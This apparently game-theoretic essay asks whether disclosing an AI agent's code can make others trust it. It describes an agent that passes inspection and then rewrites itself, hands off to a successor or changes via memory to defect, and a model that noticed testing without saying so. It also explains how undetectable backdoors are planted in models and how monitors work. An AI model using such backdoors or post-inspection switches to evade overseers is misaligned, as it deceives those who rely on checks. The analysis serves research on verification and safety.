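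Suppose Bob submits an AI that always cooperates. He could do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after seeing that rate. The same reasoning applies to 98%, and so on. Alice needs a rate of at least 85% to recover the cost of the simulation, but she has already paid by the time she sees the rate, so she will trust anything above 83.3%. Bob therefore lowers the rate to 83.3%, where Alice gains nothing by trusting the AI and has lost $2,000 by simulating it. So she won't simulate it. Without simulation, Bob prefers to defect, and Alice walks away.

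The result changes if Alice can trust the AI partially and the AI can't tell how much she trusts it. Suppose partial trust earns each side $10,000 if the AI cooperates and moves only $25,000 from Alice to Bob if it defects. Alice now prefers full trust only if *p* is above about 88.2%. If Bob lowers *p* any further, she switches to partial trust and his average income drops from about $29,000 to about $12,000, so he stops there. He also occasionally submits an AI that always defects, which gives Alice a reason to keep simulating. If simulation is cheap enough, both sides profit.

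An owner who wants others to trust an AI can avoid the problem by removing the randomness. For ordinary code, a reader can confirm this by checking, as Cooper and colleagues do, whether the code has any access to random numbers. Language models usually choose each word at random according to a list of probabilities, but the program around the model can always take the most probable word instead.

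### When the code is a table of weights

Most AI agents of current interest are neural networks, which compute their output by multiplying and adding numbers. Training adjusts some of these numbers, called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The program that does the arithmetic is short, and two agents that behave very differently can share it and differ only in their weights.

Cooper and colleagues' doubt about proofs for large networks also applies to the idea that advanced AIs will cooperate by proving things about each other's code, as Marcellino pointed out in a short post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter questioned whether the most advanced systems will still be neural networks.

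Anyone who has the weights can still run the network, so simulation works for any input that the reader can supply in advance. It doesn't reveal what the network does on inputs that nobody tries. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can exploit this. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor that lets anyone who knows a secret key get an application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

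One of their constructions works for any model. It adds a component that checks the input for a hidden, valid digital signature and changes the output if it finds one. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a tester who can only send inputs and see the outputs has practically no chance of finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee doesn't cover a tester who inspects the weights.

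The other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the standard training algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. These numbers contain a hidden pattern, and telling them apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For one type of model, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard.

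The stronger result covers only two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The result also rules out only efficient detection, and only if the cryptographic assumptions are true. Still, it shows that having every weight of a network doesn't guarantee that a reader can find out what the network will do.

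Some ways of planting a backdoor leave it discoverable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the triggers that the attacker could install. When a trigger was based on a hard cryptographic problem, the attacker could not install it and the defender could not reconstruct it.

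That helps a company worried about outsiders contaminating its data. It is less useful to a buyer dealing with the seller's own agent, because the seller controls all of the training and can write to the weights directly. The buyer would also need examples of the trigger, which the seller has no reason to provide.

The buyer has better options before and after training. If the buyer supplies the random numbers and can verify that the seller ran the agreed algorithm on them, the seller cannot plant the second kind of backdoor. Further training on the finished model is less dependable because signature backdoors can survive it, as Goldwasser and colleagues show. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how much the key holder changes the input. A backdoor also needs someone to present the key. The seller cannot do this in a program game,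 where the opponent writes the only input, but an agent that reads e-mail can receive the key from anyone.

### Reading a network's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from the numbers inside it. For years, their most ambitious aim was to break a network into understandable components and explain how these produce its behaviour, which would be the closest thing to reading its source code. Two leading teams have moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's change of direction. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's team would focus on work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

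According to Lindsey, it has been difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors are increasingly needed because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

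*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method of translating a model's internal activity into plain English. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of the activity into a description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot. Training doesn't directly require the description to be true or even readable, though in tests the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

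When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Alice's simulation is only useful if the AI can't recognise it, and a buyer with such a tool could check whether the AI had noticed the test. But the tool describes the network's activity on one input, so it makes a simulation more informative without showing what the network would do on inputs the buyer never tries.

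A principal who wants others to be able to predict its agent does best to keep neural networks out of the final decision. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, a language model wrote each program, but the program chose the moves, so an opponent had to understand only a page or two of Python. If such a program is short and uses no random numbers, anyone with a current language model can usually read it correctly, and can run it to see what it does in a particular case. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* instead uses strategies written in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets during play. People can read those strategies more easily than code, but to predict the action they also have to predict how the model will interpret them.

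## What is disclosed code worth if nobody can check it?

Proof search, simulation and careful reading support conclusions only about the text being examined. If the seller runs a different program, the buyer learns nothing from these methods about the seller's agent. Suppose the identity condition no longer holds, so each player sends the other a text, presents it as their program, and runs whatever they like.

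### How the program game collapses

If players can run programs that differ from the ones they disclosed, replacing a player's running program changes only that player's move. Both players therefore do best by running programs that defect, whatever code they disclosed, and each gets a payoff of 1.

If player 2 is careless, player 1 can disclose a text *s* that gets player 2's program to cooperate, but player 2 would earn more by replacing that program.

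If nobody can check the disclosed code, the game is the original Prisoner's Dilemma preceded by an exchange of messages. Economists had already modeled this kind of game. In the version in *Language, Meaning and Games* (Demichelis and Weibull, 2008), each player sends a message and has a rule that picks an action for every pair of messages. Here the disclosed program is the message and the running program is the rule. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes such messages as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable", and all three words fit code that nobody can check.

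The argument holds whatever *s* contains, whether it is two lines long or two million. Even a correct proof, checked in Lean, that *s* cooperates with every copy of FairBot would be about a program that nobody runs. Exchanging code for several rounds doesn't help, because the Prisoner's Dilemma still comes last. Requiring a text that is hard to produce doesn't help either. If producing it lowers every sender's payoff by *c*, an honest player ends up with 3 − *c* and a liar with 5 − *c*, so a player still gains 2 more by lying.

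### The exact-copy program as mere talk

CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with its exact copy, shows most clearly what the players have lost. Suppose player 2 shows CliqueBot and really runs it. These are the payoffs, with player 1's first:

| Player 1 shows | Player 1 runs | True disclosure | Unbacked disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | CliqueBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
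| CliqueBot | DefectBot | impossible | 5, 0 |

Only the last row differs, but that difference destroys the equilibrium. CliqueBot's comparison still works, but a match now shows only that both players sent the same text. Sending the text no longer commits a player to running it. CliqueBot is also easy to cheat, because its owner has to tell the other side exactly which text to send.

Demichelis and Weibull mention a spoken equivalent: "I will take action a if also you send this message". Two people who both say this have made their intentions clear, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma each still earns more by breaking the promise.

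Guaranteeing only one disclosure doesn't restore cooperation. If player 2's text is certain to be genuine and player 1's isn't, player 1 can show CliqueBot, run DefectBot and get 5. Player 2 can foresee this and will submit DefectBot. A sale can be easier. If the buyer inspects the seller's program before deciding whether to pay, only that program needs to be genuine.

### What a reader can learn from talk

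Cheap talk can be informative. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a company is about to hire Sally for either a demanding job or an easy one, and wants to match the job to her ability, which only she knows. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way and the company learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that between these extremes, a sender with a limited reason to exaggerate can still convey something, but only in vague terms. The more the two sides' interests diverge, the vaguer the message has to be.

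Like the Sally who wants the demanding job, a seller offering an agent usually wants the buyer to expect cooperation, whether the seller is honest or not. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) formally distinguishes cheap talk as the case where the sender has the same messages available whatever the truth is. DefectBot's owner can send CliqueBot's text as easily as CliqueBot's owner can. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare say that no equilibrium conveys any information when the sender always wants the same response.

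Alice is deciding whether to let Bobble's AI manage her savings. Trusting the AI earns her $25,000 if it cooperates and loses her $100,000 if it defects, so she should trust it only if she is more than 80% sure that it will cooperate. If every company, honest or not, shows her the same cooperative program, reading it doesn't change how sure she is, so the code is worth nothing to her.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a player who believes the message has no reason to cooperate, because defection dominates. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona who played for money. One player in each pair first sent a written statement of which action they intended to take. Senders announced cooperation in 71 of 90 rounds. In those 71 rounds, senders cooperated 7 times and receivers 6 times.

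### Games of pure coordination

Unchecked code can be as good as verified code when neither side would gain by lying. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Susan and Roberto want to eat together but haven't agreed where. The town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Meeting at a good restaurant is worth 3 to each of them, and meeting at the station is worth 1. If they go to different good restaurants, both get 0.

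Suppose Susan and Roberto each have a program that books a table, and Susan sends Roberto code that books at the second restaurant. If he believes she will run it, he will book there too, and then she gets 3 only by running the code she sent. Farrell and Rabin call such a message *self-committing*, because a sender who expects to be believed has a reason to do what the message says. It is also *self-signalling*, meaning Susan wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true. If she were going to the third restaurant, she would want him to know that.

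Without any message, they might each pick one of the good restaurants at random, which earns them 1 on average, or both go to the station as the obvious meeting place, which also earns them 1. The unchecked program is therefore worth 2 to each of them.

In theory, Roberto could still treat the text as noise. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the sender therefore has no reason to choose them carefully. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible when the players share a language. Players who exchange code share an especially precise one, since a programming language defines what any program would do if someone ran it.

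Messages are less reliable if both players send one at the same time and each prefers a different outcome. If Pat's program books seats at a boxing match and Chris's books seats at the opera, both people may have described their programs sincerely, but they still haven't agreed where to go. Letting only one of them send a message would solve this, but it would also give that person their favourite evening.

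Cheap talk can also help players prepare for a genuine program game. Two principals who want to use CliqueBot can agree on its exact text by e-mail. If one proposes a version and the other adopts it, the proposer gets 3 by submitting that version and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so the proposal is credible. This works only because the programs they then submit actually run.

### Aumann's example

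One might expect unchecked messages to work whenever both players prefer the same outcome. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued against this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a game with these payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Row plays safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Farrell and Rabin describe the game as two hunters who can catch a stag together or rabbits alone. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects the other to cooperate wants to cooperate too, because cooperating then earns 9 and playing safe earns 8. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the best outcome for both. But both players playing safe is also an equilibrium, and cooperating is risky because a player who cooperates alone earns 0. If the other player cooperates with probability *x*, cooperating earns 9*x*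 on average and playing safe earns 8*x* + 7(1 − *x*), or 7 + *x*. Cooperating is better only if *x* is above 7/8.

Suppose Alice and Bob, the players in Aumann's telling, agree to cooperate and then choose separately. The agreement tells Alice nothing about what Bob will do, because he would have made it whether or not he intended to cooperate. If he intends to cooperate, he wants her to cooperate too. If he doesn't trust her and intends to play safe, he still wants her to cooperate, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. So if she would have played safe without the agreement, she should play safe now. Bob can reason the same way about her.

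In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise to cooperate is self-committing but not self-signalling, and the same is true of a disclosed program. A cautious owner whose agent will play safe has a reason to show cooperative code, even though the owner prefers mutual cooperation to any other outcome.

True disclosure would remove the difficulty, because players would no longer need to be 7/8 sure that the other will cooperate. In a genuine program game, a player who submits CliqueBot gets 9 against another CliqueBot. Against any other program CliqueBot plays safe, so its owner never gets less than 7.

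Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway, and experiments partly support them. Charness ran three versions of the game, one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Without messages, both players cooperated in 16% of cases. When one player could first send a written statement of intent, senders announced cooperation in 315 of 330 rounds, and both players cooperated in 282 of those rounds. The same kind of message had almost no effect in his Prisoner's Dilemma, so the students weren't simply keeping their word out of habit.

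The messages were much less effective when the sender had to choose an action before writing the message. Senders still announced cooperation in 147 of 180 rounds, but both players cooperated in only 68 of those. Two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, and two almost always played safe. In theory, the order shouldn't matter, since the receiver sees the same message either way. Charness suggests that choosing the action first makes it more obvious that the message might be self-serving. Disclosed code probably resembles this version, because the owner has usually installed the running program before disclosing any code.

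Messages from both sides also gave weaker results. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players announce their intentions in a game with Aumann's structure. Players announced cooperation 81% of the time but chose it 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. Even when both had announced it, only half of their choices were cooperative, compared with 96% in a similar game where a player who plays safe doesn't care what the other does. Aumann's argument predicts this difference, although messages increased cooperation more than he allowed.

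### A cost of showing false code

Honest disclosure can survive without any verification if lying is expensive enough. Let *k* be what a player loses by showing a program that they don't run, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Suppose both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma show CliqueBot and run it. A player who considers departing from this has three relevant options:

- show and run CliqueBot, for a payoff of 3,
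- show and run DefectBot, for a payoff of 1,
- show CliqueBot and run DefectBot, for a payoff of 5 − *k*.

An honest player gets 3 and a liar gets 5 − *k*, so honesty is stable only if *k* is at least 2. If *k* is 1.5, a liar gets 3.5 and the arrangement breaks down. A high *k* makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who openly show and run DefectBot are also in equilibrium.

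In Aumann's game, a smaller penalty for lying is enough. A player who intends to play safe gains only 8 − 7 = 1 by making the other player expect cooperation. If the penalty, *k*, is above 1, that player does better by telling the truth, so a player who shows cooperative code probably intends to cooperate.

The necessary cost grows with the stakes, so a cost that keeps people honest in small deals may be too low to do so in a large one. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a thousand times larger, *k* has to be at least 2,000. Bobble then makes $25,000 if its AI cooperates with a trusting Alice and $150,000 if it defects, so showing Alice false code would have to cost Bobble at least $125,000.

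*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) studies cases where lying is possible but costly. In its model, the sender knows a number, such as the quality of a product, and wants the receiver to think it is higher. Bigger lies cost more. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver allows for this. A sender who told the truth would seem worse than they are, because the receiver would still discount the claim. As *k*, the weight on the cost of lying, rises, senders exaggerate less and their messages become more informative. Sellers whose code differs by degree, for example in how often it cooperates, might exaggerate in their disclosures in the same way.

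### Where the cost could come from

Kartik lists three things that can deter lying: penalties if a later check exposes the lie, the work of falsifying information, and people's dislike of lying. Falsifying code takes almost no work. A manager who reports false profits may have to make a whole set of accounts agree, but an owner whose program cooperates until a large payment arrives and then defects can delete the line that defects and show the rest. What remains is real, working code and may be very long, so a long program can be as easy to falsify as a short one.

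People seem to dislike lying, though how much varies. Demichelis and Weibull cite experiments by Gneezy in which the average person avoided a lie that would gain them little and cost someone else a lot. They also cite a later analysis by Hurkens and Kartik, who couldn't rule out that some people never lie while others lie whenever it pays. In Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma, a sender who broke a promise to cooperate gained 30 or 60 pesetas (about 20 to 40 US cents), depending on what the other player did. Senders broke their promise in 64 of 71 cases.

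Demichelis and Weibull argue that even a very weak preference for honesty can matter in games like Aumann's. They assume that people tell the truth only when a lie would gain them nothing. They prove that only the best equilibrium is stable in the long run when a population plays such a game repeatedly and its language allows both precise promises and the message "I promise nothing". Heller (2014), in a comment also titled *Language, Meaning, and Games*, shows that the result depends on treating honesty only as a tie-breaker. If people instead have a slight dislike of lying that they weigh against other gains, worse equilibria can remain stable. In his example, a population can stay at an average payoff of about 1.75 when 3 was possible.

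Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, gives another reason for caution. He studies senders who, like sellers, want almost the same response whatever the truth is. He finds that when there are more than two possible states of the world, a slight aversion to lying supports communication only in some cases. It is also unclear whose aversion to lying would protect a buyer. Any aversion built into the seller's agent is part of its running program, which the buyer can't see, so the buyer has to rely on that of the person who sends the text.

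Reputation is more promising, because the loss from damaging it can grow with the value of future business. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann describes how the theory of repeated games can explain trust and cooperation among selfish players. Suppose that after each deal there is a probability δ (delta) of another one, and that a player caught showing false code gets 1 instead of 3 in every later deal. The expected loss is 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ). This reaches the required 2 when δ is 0.5 and rises to 18 when δ is 0.9.

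The calculation assumes that the liar can't start again under a new name and that no single deal is worth more than all the later ones together. It also assumes that future partners find out about the lie. The lie is easy to detect if the disclosed program would certainly have cooperated and the agent defected. If the disclosed program cooperates only 90% of the time, its owner can blame a single defection on chance, and partners need a long record of deals to tell whether the owner lied.

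## How reliable must an inspection be?

If an inspection before the deal reveals that an agent runs different code from the code it shows, the other side can still refuse to cooperate. Damage to a liar's reputation comes only after the victim has lost. No real inspection catches every fake, but it can deter cheating if the chance of exposure is high enough that an agent no longer expects to gain by it.

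### The minimum detection rate

Suppose each player of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows a program that inspects its opponent, cooperates if the opponent passes, and otherwise defects. For now, assume an agent that really runs this program always passes. An agent that runs anything else fails with probability *d*, the detection rate.

Two honest players get 3 each. A player who secretly runs DefectBot gets 5 if the inspection misses it and 1 if it is exposed. If *d* is the probability of exposure, that player averages 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*. Honesty does at least as well if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2.

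For other games, let *T* be the payoff from cheating successfully, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation, and *P* the payoff from cheating when the other side finds out. The same steps give

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

This threshold rises when the gain from cheating grows relative to the other payoffs. Bobble earns $150,000 if its AI cheats Alice successfully, $25,000 if it cooperates, and nothing if she walks away, so an inspection has to catch a cheating AI at least five times out of six. If *T* were 100 in the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of 5, *d* would have to be about 98%. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change the threshold, whereas the cost of lying needed to keep an unchecked player honest grows with the stakes.

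*Translucent Players* (2016) uses a similar calculation to explain why people cooperate in experiments. In its model, people considering defecting believe that another player will notice with probability α and defect in response. With the usual payoffs, someone who expects the other player to cooperate should also cooperate if α is at least 1/2.

### False alarms

Inspections also fail honest agents, for example when a harmless software update makes the running program look different from the disclosed one. Let *f* be the probability of such a false alarm, and suppose that it is 0.1 for each player and that the two tests err independently. Two honest players then face these possibilities:

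| Results of the two tests | Probability | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both players pass | 0.81 | 3 |
| Only player 2 fails, so player 1 defects | 0.09 | 5 |
| Only player 1 fails, so player 2 defects | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both players fail | 0.01 | 1 |

Player 1 averages 2.89. A cheat still averages 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must now be at least 2.11/4, or about 0.53. For any *f*, honest players average 3 − *f* − *f*², and the threshold for *d* is (2 + *f* + *f*²)/4. If the two false alarms always occurred together, perhaps because both players used the same faulty testing service, the honest average would fall to 2.8 and the threshold would rise to 0.55.

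Repeating a weak test can make it adequate. If one test catches 30% of cheats, two independent tests catch 51%, which is just enough if there are no false alarms. If each test also fails 10% of honest agents, two tests together fail 19% of them, and the share of cheats that must be caught rises to 56%. Three tests are enough, since they catch 66% of cheats and the threshold is then 59%, but the average payoff of honest agents drops to 2.66. Repetition also helps only if the tests err independently, and a disguise that fools a test once will probably fool the same test again.

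All these calculations assume that a player cooperates when its opponent passes the test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who could still choose at that point would defect. The rule "cooperate if the test passes" must therefore be part of the program that the other side inspects, and the program's owner must not be able to override it after seeing the result.

Alice seems not to need such a rule, because it is in her own interest to trust an AI that passes a good test and avoid one that fails. But false alarms cause a different problem for an inspector who is free to choose.

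### Why a confident observer ignores the test

Suppose Alice is certain that Bobble has submitted an honest AI. If the AI fails the test, she will conclude that the test was wrong and trust the AI anyway, so Bobble can submit a cheating AI and make $150,000. Her certainty therefore can't be justified in equilibrium, however rare false alarms are.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) examines a standard economic model of commitment, where one player acts first and a second player observes the action before responding. The first player often gains by committing to an action that influences the second. Bagwell showed that even slight noise in the observation eliminates this advantage in every pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises).

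His example, which Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through numerically, has two possible actions for each player. They can be read as the output levels of two competing firms, with the first firm's payoff listed first:

| | Second firm: low output | Second firm: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| First firm: high output | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| First firm: normal output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

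If the firms choose at the same time, normal output is best for the first firm whatever the second firm does. The second firm responds with normal output, and both earn 4. If the second firm can see the first firm's choice, the first firm does better to commit to high output. The second firm then cuts its own output, because that earns it 2 instead of 1, and the first firm earns 5.

Now suppose the second firm gets a report of the first firm's output that is right 99% of the time. If it is sure that the first firm chose high output, it will dismiss a report of normal output as an error and choose low output anyway. The first firm can then switch to normal output and earn 6, so high output can't be part of a pure-strategy equilibrium. In the only such equilibrium, both firms choose normal output and earn 4, as they would if the first firm couldn't commit. The result is the same if the report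 is right 99.9999% of the time.

The argument requires that every action could produce every report. If a test sometimes misses cheats but never fails an honest agent, a failure proves that the agent is a cheat, and Alice will walk away however confident she was before. So for an inspector who is free to choose, a tiny rate of false alarms can do more harm than a moderate rate of missed cheats.

An inspection that sometimes reveals nothing is also less of a problem than one that misleads. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example in which the second firm either sees the first firm's output exactly or sees nothing, and knows which. The first firm earns 7 by committing to high output. If it secretly chooses normal output, it earns 10 when the second firm sees nothing and 6 when the second firm sees the output. Commitment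 is a pure-strategy equilibrium if the second firm sees the output at least three-quarters of the time. The detection formula gives the same threshold, (10 − 7)/(10 − 6) = 3/4.

### Keeping the observer uncertain

Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small.

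In the example with a 99% accurate report, the first firm chooses high output 99% of the time in this equilibrium. A report of high output is then almost certainly true, so the second firm responds with low output. A report of normal output is equally likely to be true or false, because each case has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01. The second firm is therefore willing to randomise, and it chooses low output 49% of the time after such a report, which makes the first firm indifferent between its two options. The first firm earns about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

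The first firm occasionally breaks its commitment, which gives the second a reason to take the reports seriously. Turocy calculates that such an equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time. In a third equilibrium, the first firm rarely chooses high output and earns little more than 4.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one close to full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag studied how populations of players learn or evolve, and almost all the processes they considered led to the outcome without commitment. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that slight noise leaves at least one of the full-observation outcomes approximately intact, except for special combinations of payoffs.

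The observer may also be uncertain because the first mover has private information, such as its own production costs. Maggi showed in 1999 that commitment can then regain its value without randomisation. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real observers are almost never completely sure of another player's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so they usually have some reason to look. This seems right for a buyer like Alice, who may not know whether Bobble is an honest company. If she thinks that 5% of such companies cheat, and a test catches 90% of cheats and fails 1% of honest agents, then about 83% of the agents that fail are cheats, and she should walk away from them.

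### When looking costs something

An observer who is already confident of what the first mover will do also has no reason to pay for an inspection, even a perfect one. Várdy showed in 2004 that any cost of observing the first mover, however small, eliminates the value of commitment in pure-strategy equilibria. A mixed equilibrium preserves that value if the cost is low enough. The equilibrium in which Alice pays to simulate Bobble's AI is an example.

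Randomising doesn't always help. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) considers two groups that spend money on lobbying to win a political favour. The second group can pay to find out how much the first has spent. The first group can spend any amount, but exactly one amount is best for the first group, whatever the chance that the second group looks. The first group therefore can't credibly randomise. The second group can work out the amount without paying to look, so the first group gains nothing by moving first if looking costs anything at all.

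That result reverses if the observer pays to see an outcome that depends partly on luck. A long jumper who knows exactly how hard a rival will try still doesn't know how far the rival will jump, so looking is worth a small cost. The first mover then keeps the full value of commitment.

In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy extended the negative result to many standard models of competition between companies. They also found that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational, for example if they usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024), Pelosse lets the observer choose how precise an observation to buy, but makes perfect precision prohibitively expensive. If the first mover is the favourite to win, this contest has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves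 the value of commitment.

### What people do in experiments

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with economics students in Berlin who played for money. First movers wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip that determined whether the signal on the outside would be correct. Each student played several rounds, always with a different partner.

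With 1% noise, 13 of 20 first movers chose the commitment action in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with 10% noise, it rose from 3 to 9 of 11. Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium predicts that players will choose this action less often as they gain experience.

The second movers mostly treated the signal as fact. In the games with noise, they ignored a signal of commitment in 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5%. Other students, who saw the commitment directly, failed to respond as the first mover wanted in 10.4% of cases. Commitment was profitable because second movers followed the signals, and first movers learned that they did. The results are also roughly consistent with the mixed equilibrium, but too few second movers saw the other signal to test that prediction properly.

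*Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002) reports an experiment in which followers saw either the leader's exact choice or nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choice, though they didn't fully exploit the advantage. In Morgan and Várdy's 2004 experiment on costly observation, commitment kept its value when the cost of looking was low but lost it when the cost was high.

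These experiments suggest that a buyer like Alice would pay attention to a good test, but they don't show that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate after one. In Huck and Müller's game, a second mover who believed the signal earned the most by following it, whereas defection dominates in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Programs that must act on the result

Bagwell's argument doesn't apply to a program that has to defect whenever its opponent fails the test. Between two honest players, every failure is a false alarm, but the program still has to defect. So when *f* = 0.1 and *d* is above 0.53, mutual honesty is an equilibrium in which neither owner randomises. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer likewise conclude that if the second mover must take an observation into account, commitment can have value even when the observation provides no new information.

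Duclaux and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out cooperation here either. It applies to players who can always swap in a program that looks the same to the opponent, and even an imperfect inspection can sometimes detect the swap. Cooperation still requires a high enough detection rate.

A small payoff loss from inspecting is also less damaging when programs must inspect. If each inspection lowers a player's payoff by *c* and there are no false alarms, an honest player gets 3 − *c*. A cheat who skips the inspection still averages 5 − 4*d*, so honesty does at least as well only if *d* is at least (2 + *c*)/4. When *c* is 0.2, this threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

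This works only if the inspection can also expose a program that cooperates without inspecting anyone. If it can't, each owner can save 0.2 by secretly leaving out the inspection. Once both have done so, either can run DefectBot undetected, and cooperation collapses for the reason Várdy identified.

Alice could also try to bind herself to a program that walks away from any AI that fails inspection. If Bobble is certain that she has done this, it will submit an honest AI and dismiss any sign that her program is more lenient. She would then gain by secretly installing a lenient program, because it wouldn't turn away honest AIs after false alarms. Bagwell's argument would apply to her commitment instead of Bobble's. To prevent this, Bobble's program would have to inspect hers and be bound to act on the result.

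## What if the code changes after it has been inspected?

Even an inspection that catches every fake shows only which program is running at that moment. Suppose two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma inspect each other without error at noon and act at one o'clock. Each player's program cooperates at one o'clock if the other player passed at noon. Player 1 runs this program at noon and passes, then installs DefectBot at half past twelve. Player 2's program still cooperates because player 1 passed at noon, so player 1 gets 5 instead of 3.

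Before noon, player 1 had no such opportunity, because an agent that runs DefectBot during the inspection fails it and gets 1. After noon, nothing player 1 installs can affect player 2's move, so defection dominates again, as it does when nobody can check the code. Player 2 can make the same switch, and then both get 1.

In program games, the code has no chance to change after it is inspected. Even in the version by Duclaux and colleagues where a program receives only a belief about its opponent, that belief depends on the program the opponent actually submitted, and that same program makes the opponent's move.

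A switch is less tempting if the other player might notice it. Kovařík and colleagues describe a framework in which players tentatively choose a strategy, and each has some chance of seeing the other depart from it. If player 2's program defects whenever it notices a switch, it has to notice at least half of them to deter player 1 from switching. An inspection needs the same detection rate, but here player 2 has to keep watching until the players act.

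### Four ways an agent can change

An agent can rewrite itself after inspection. A short script can overwrite its own file, and an AI agent with access to the computer it runs on can edit its own instructions. Someone inspecting the code may foresee the rewrite, because the program has to contain whatever starts it. This helps little if the agent is a language model with general tools, since its code permits almost any change.

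The principal can also replace the program. The inspected code gives no warning of this, because it plays no part in the replacement.

An agent can leave its own code unchanged but hand the decision to a successor, such as a newer version of itself or another agent that it hires for the task. Comparing the agent's file before and after the handoff will show no difference. To know what will happen, the counterpart has to inspect the successor too, or at least the rule the agent uses to pick one.

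Finally, new data can change what the same code does. CliqueBot has no memory and sees only its opponent's text, so its behavior can't change this way, but many AI agents store notes on past tasks and consult them later. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) covers agents whose experience updates something they reuse, such as model weights, memory, tools or workflow rules.

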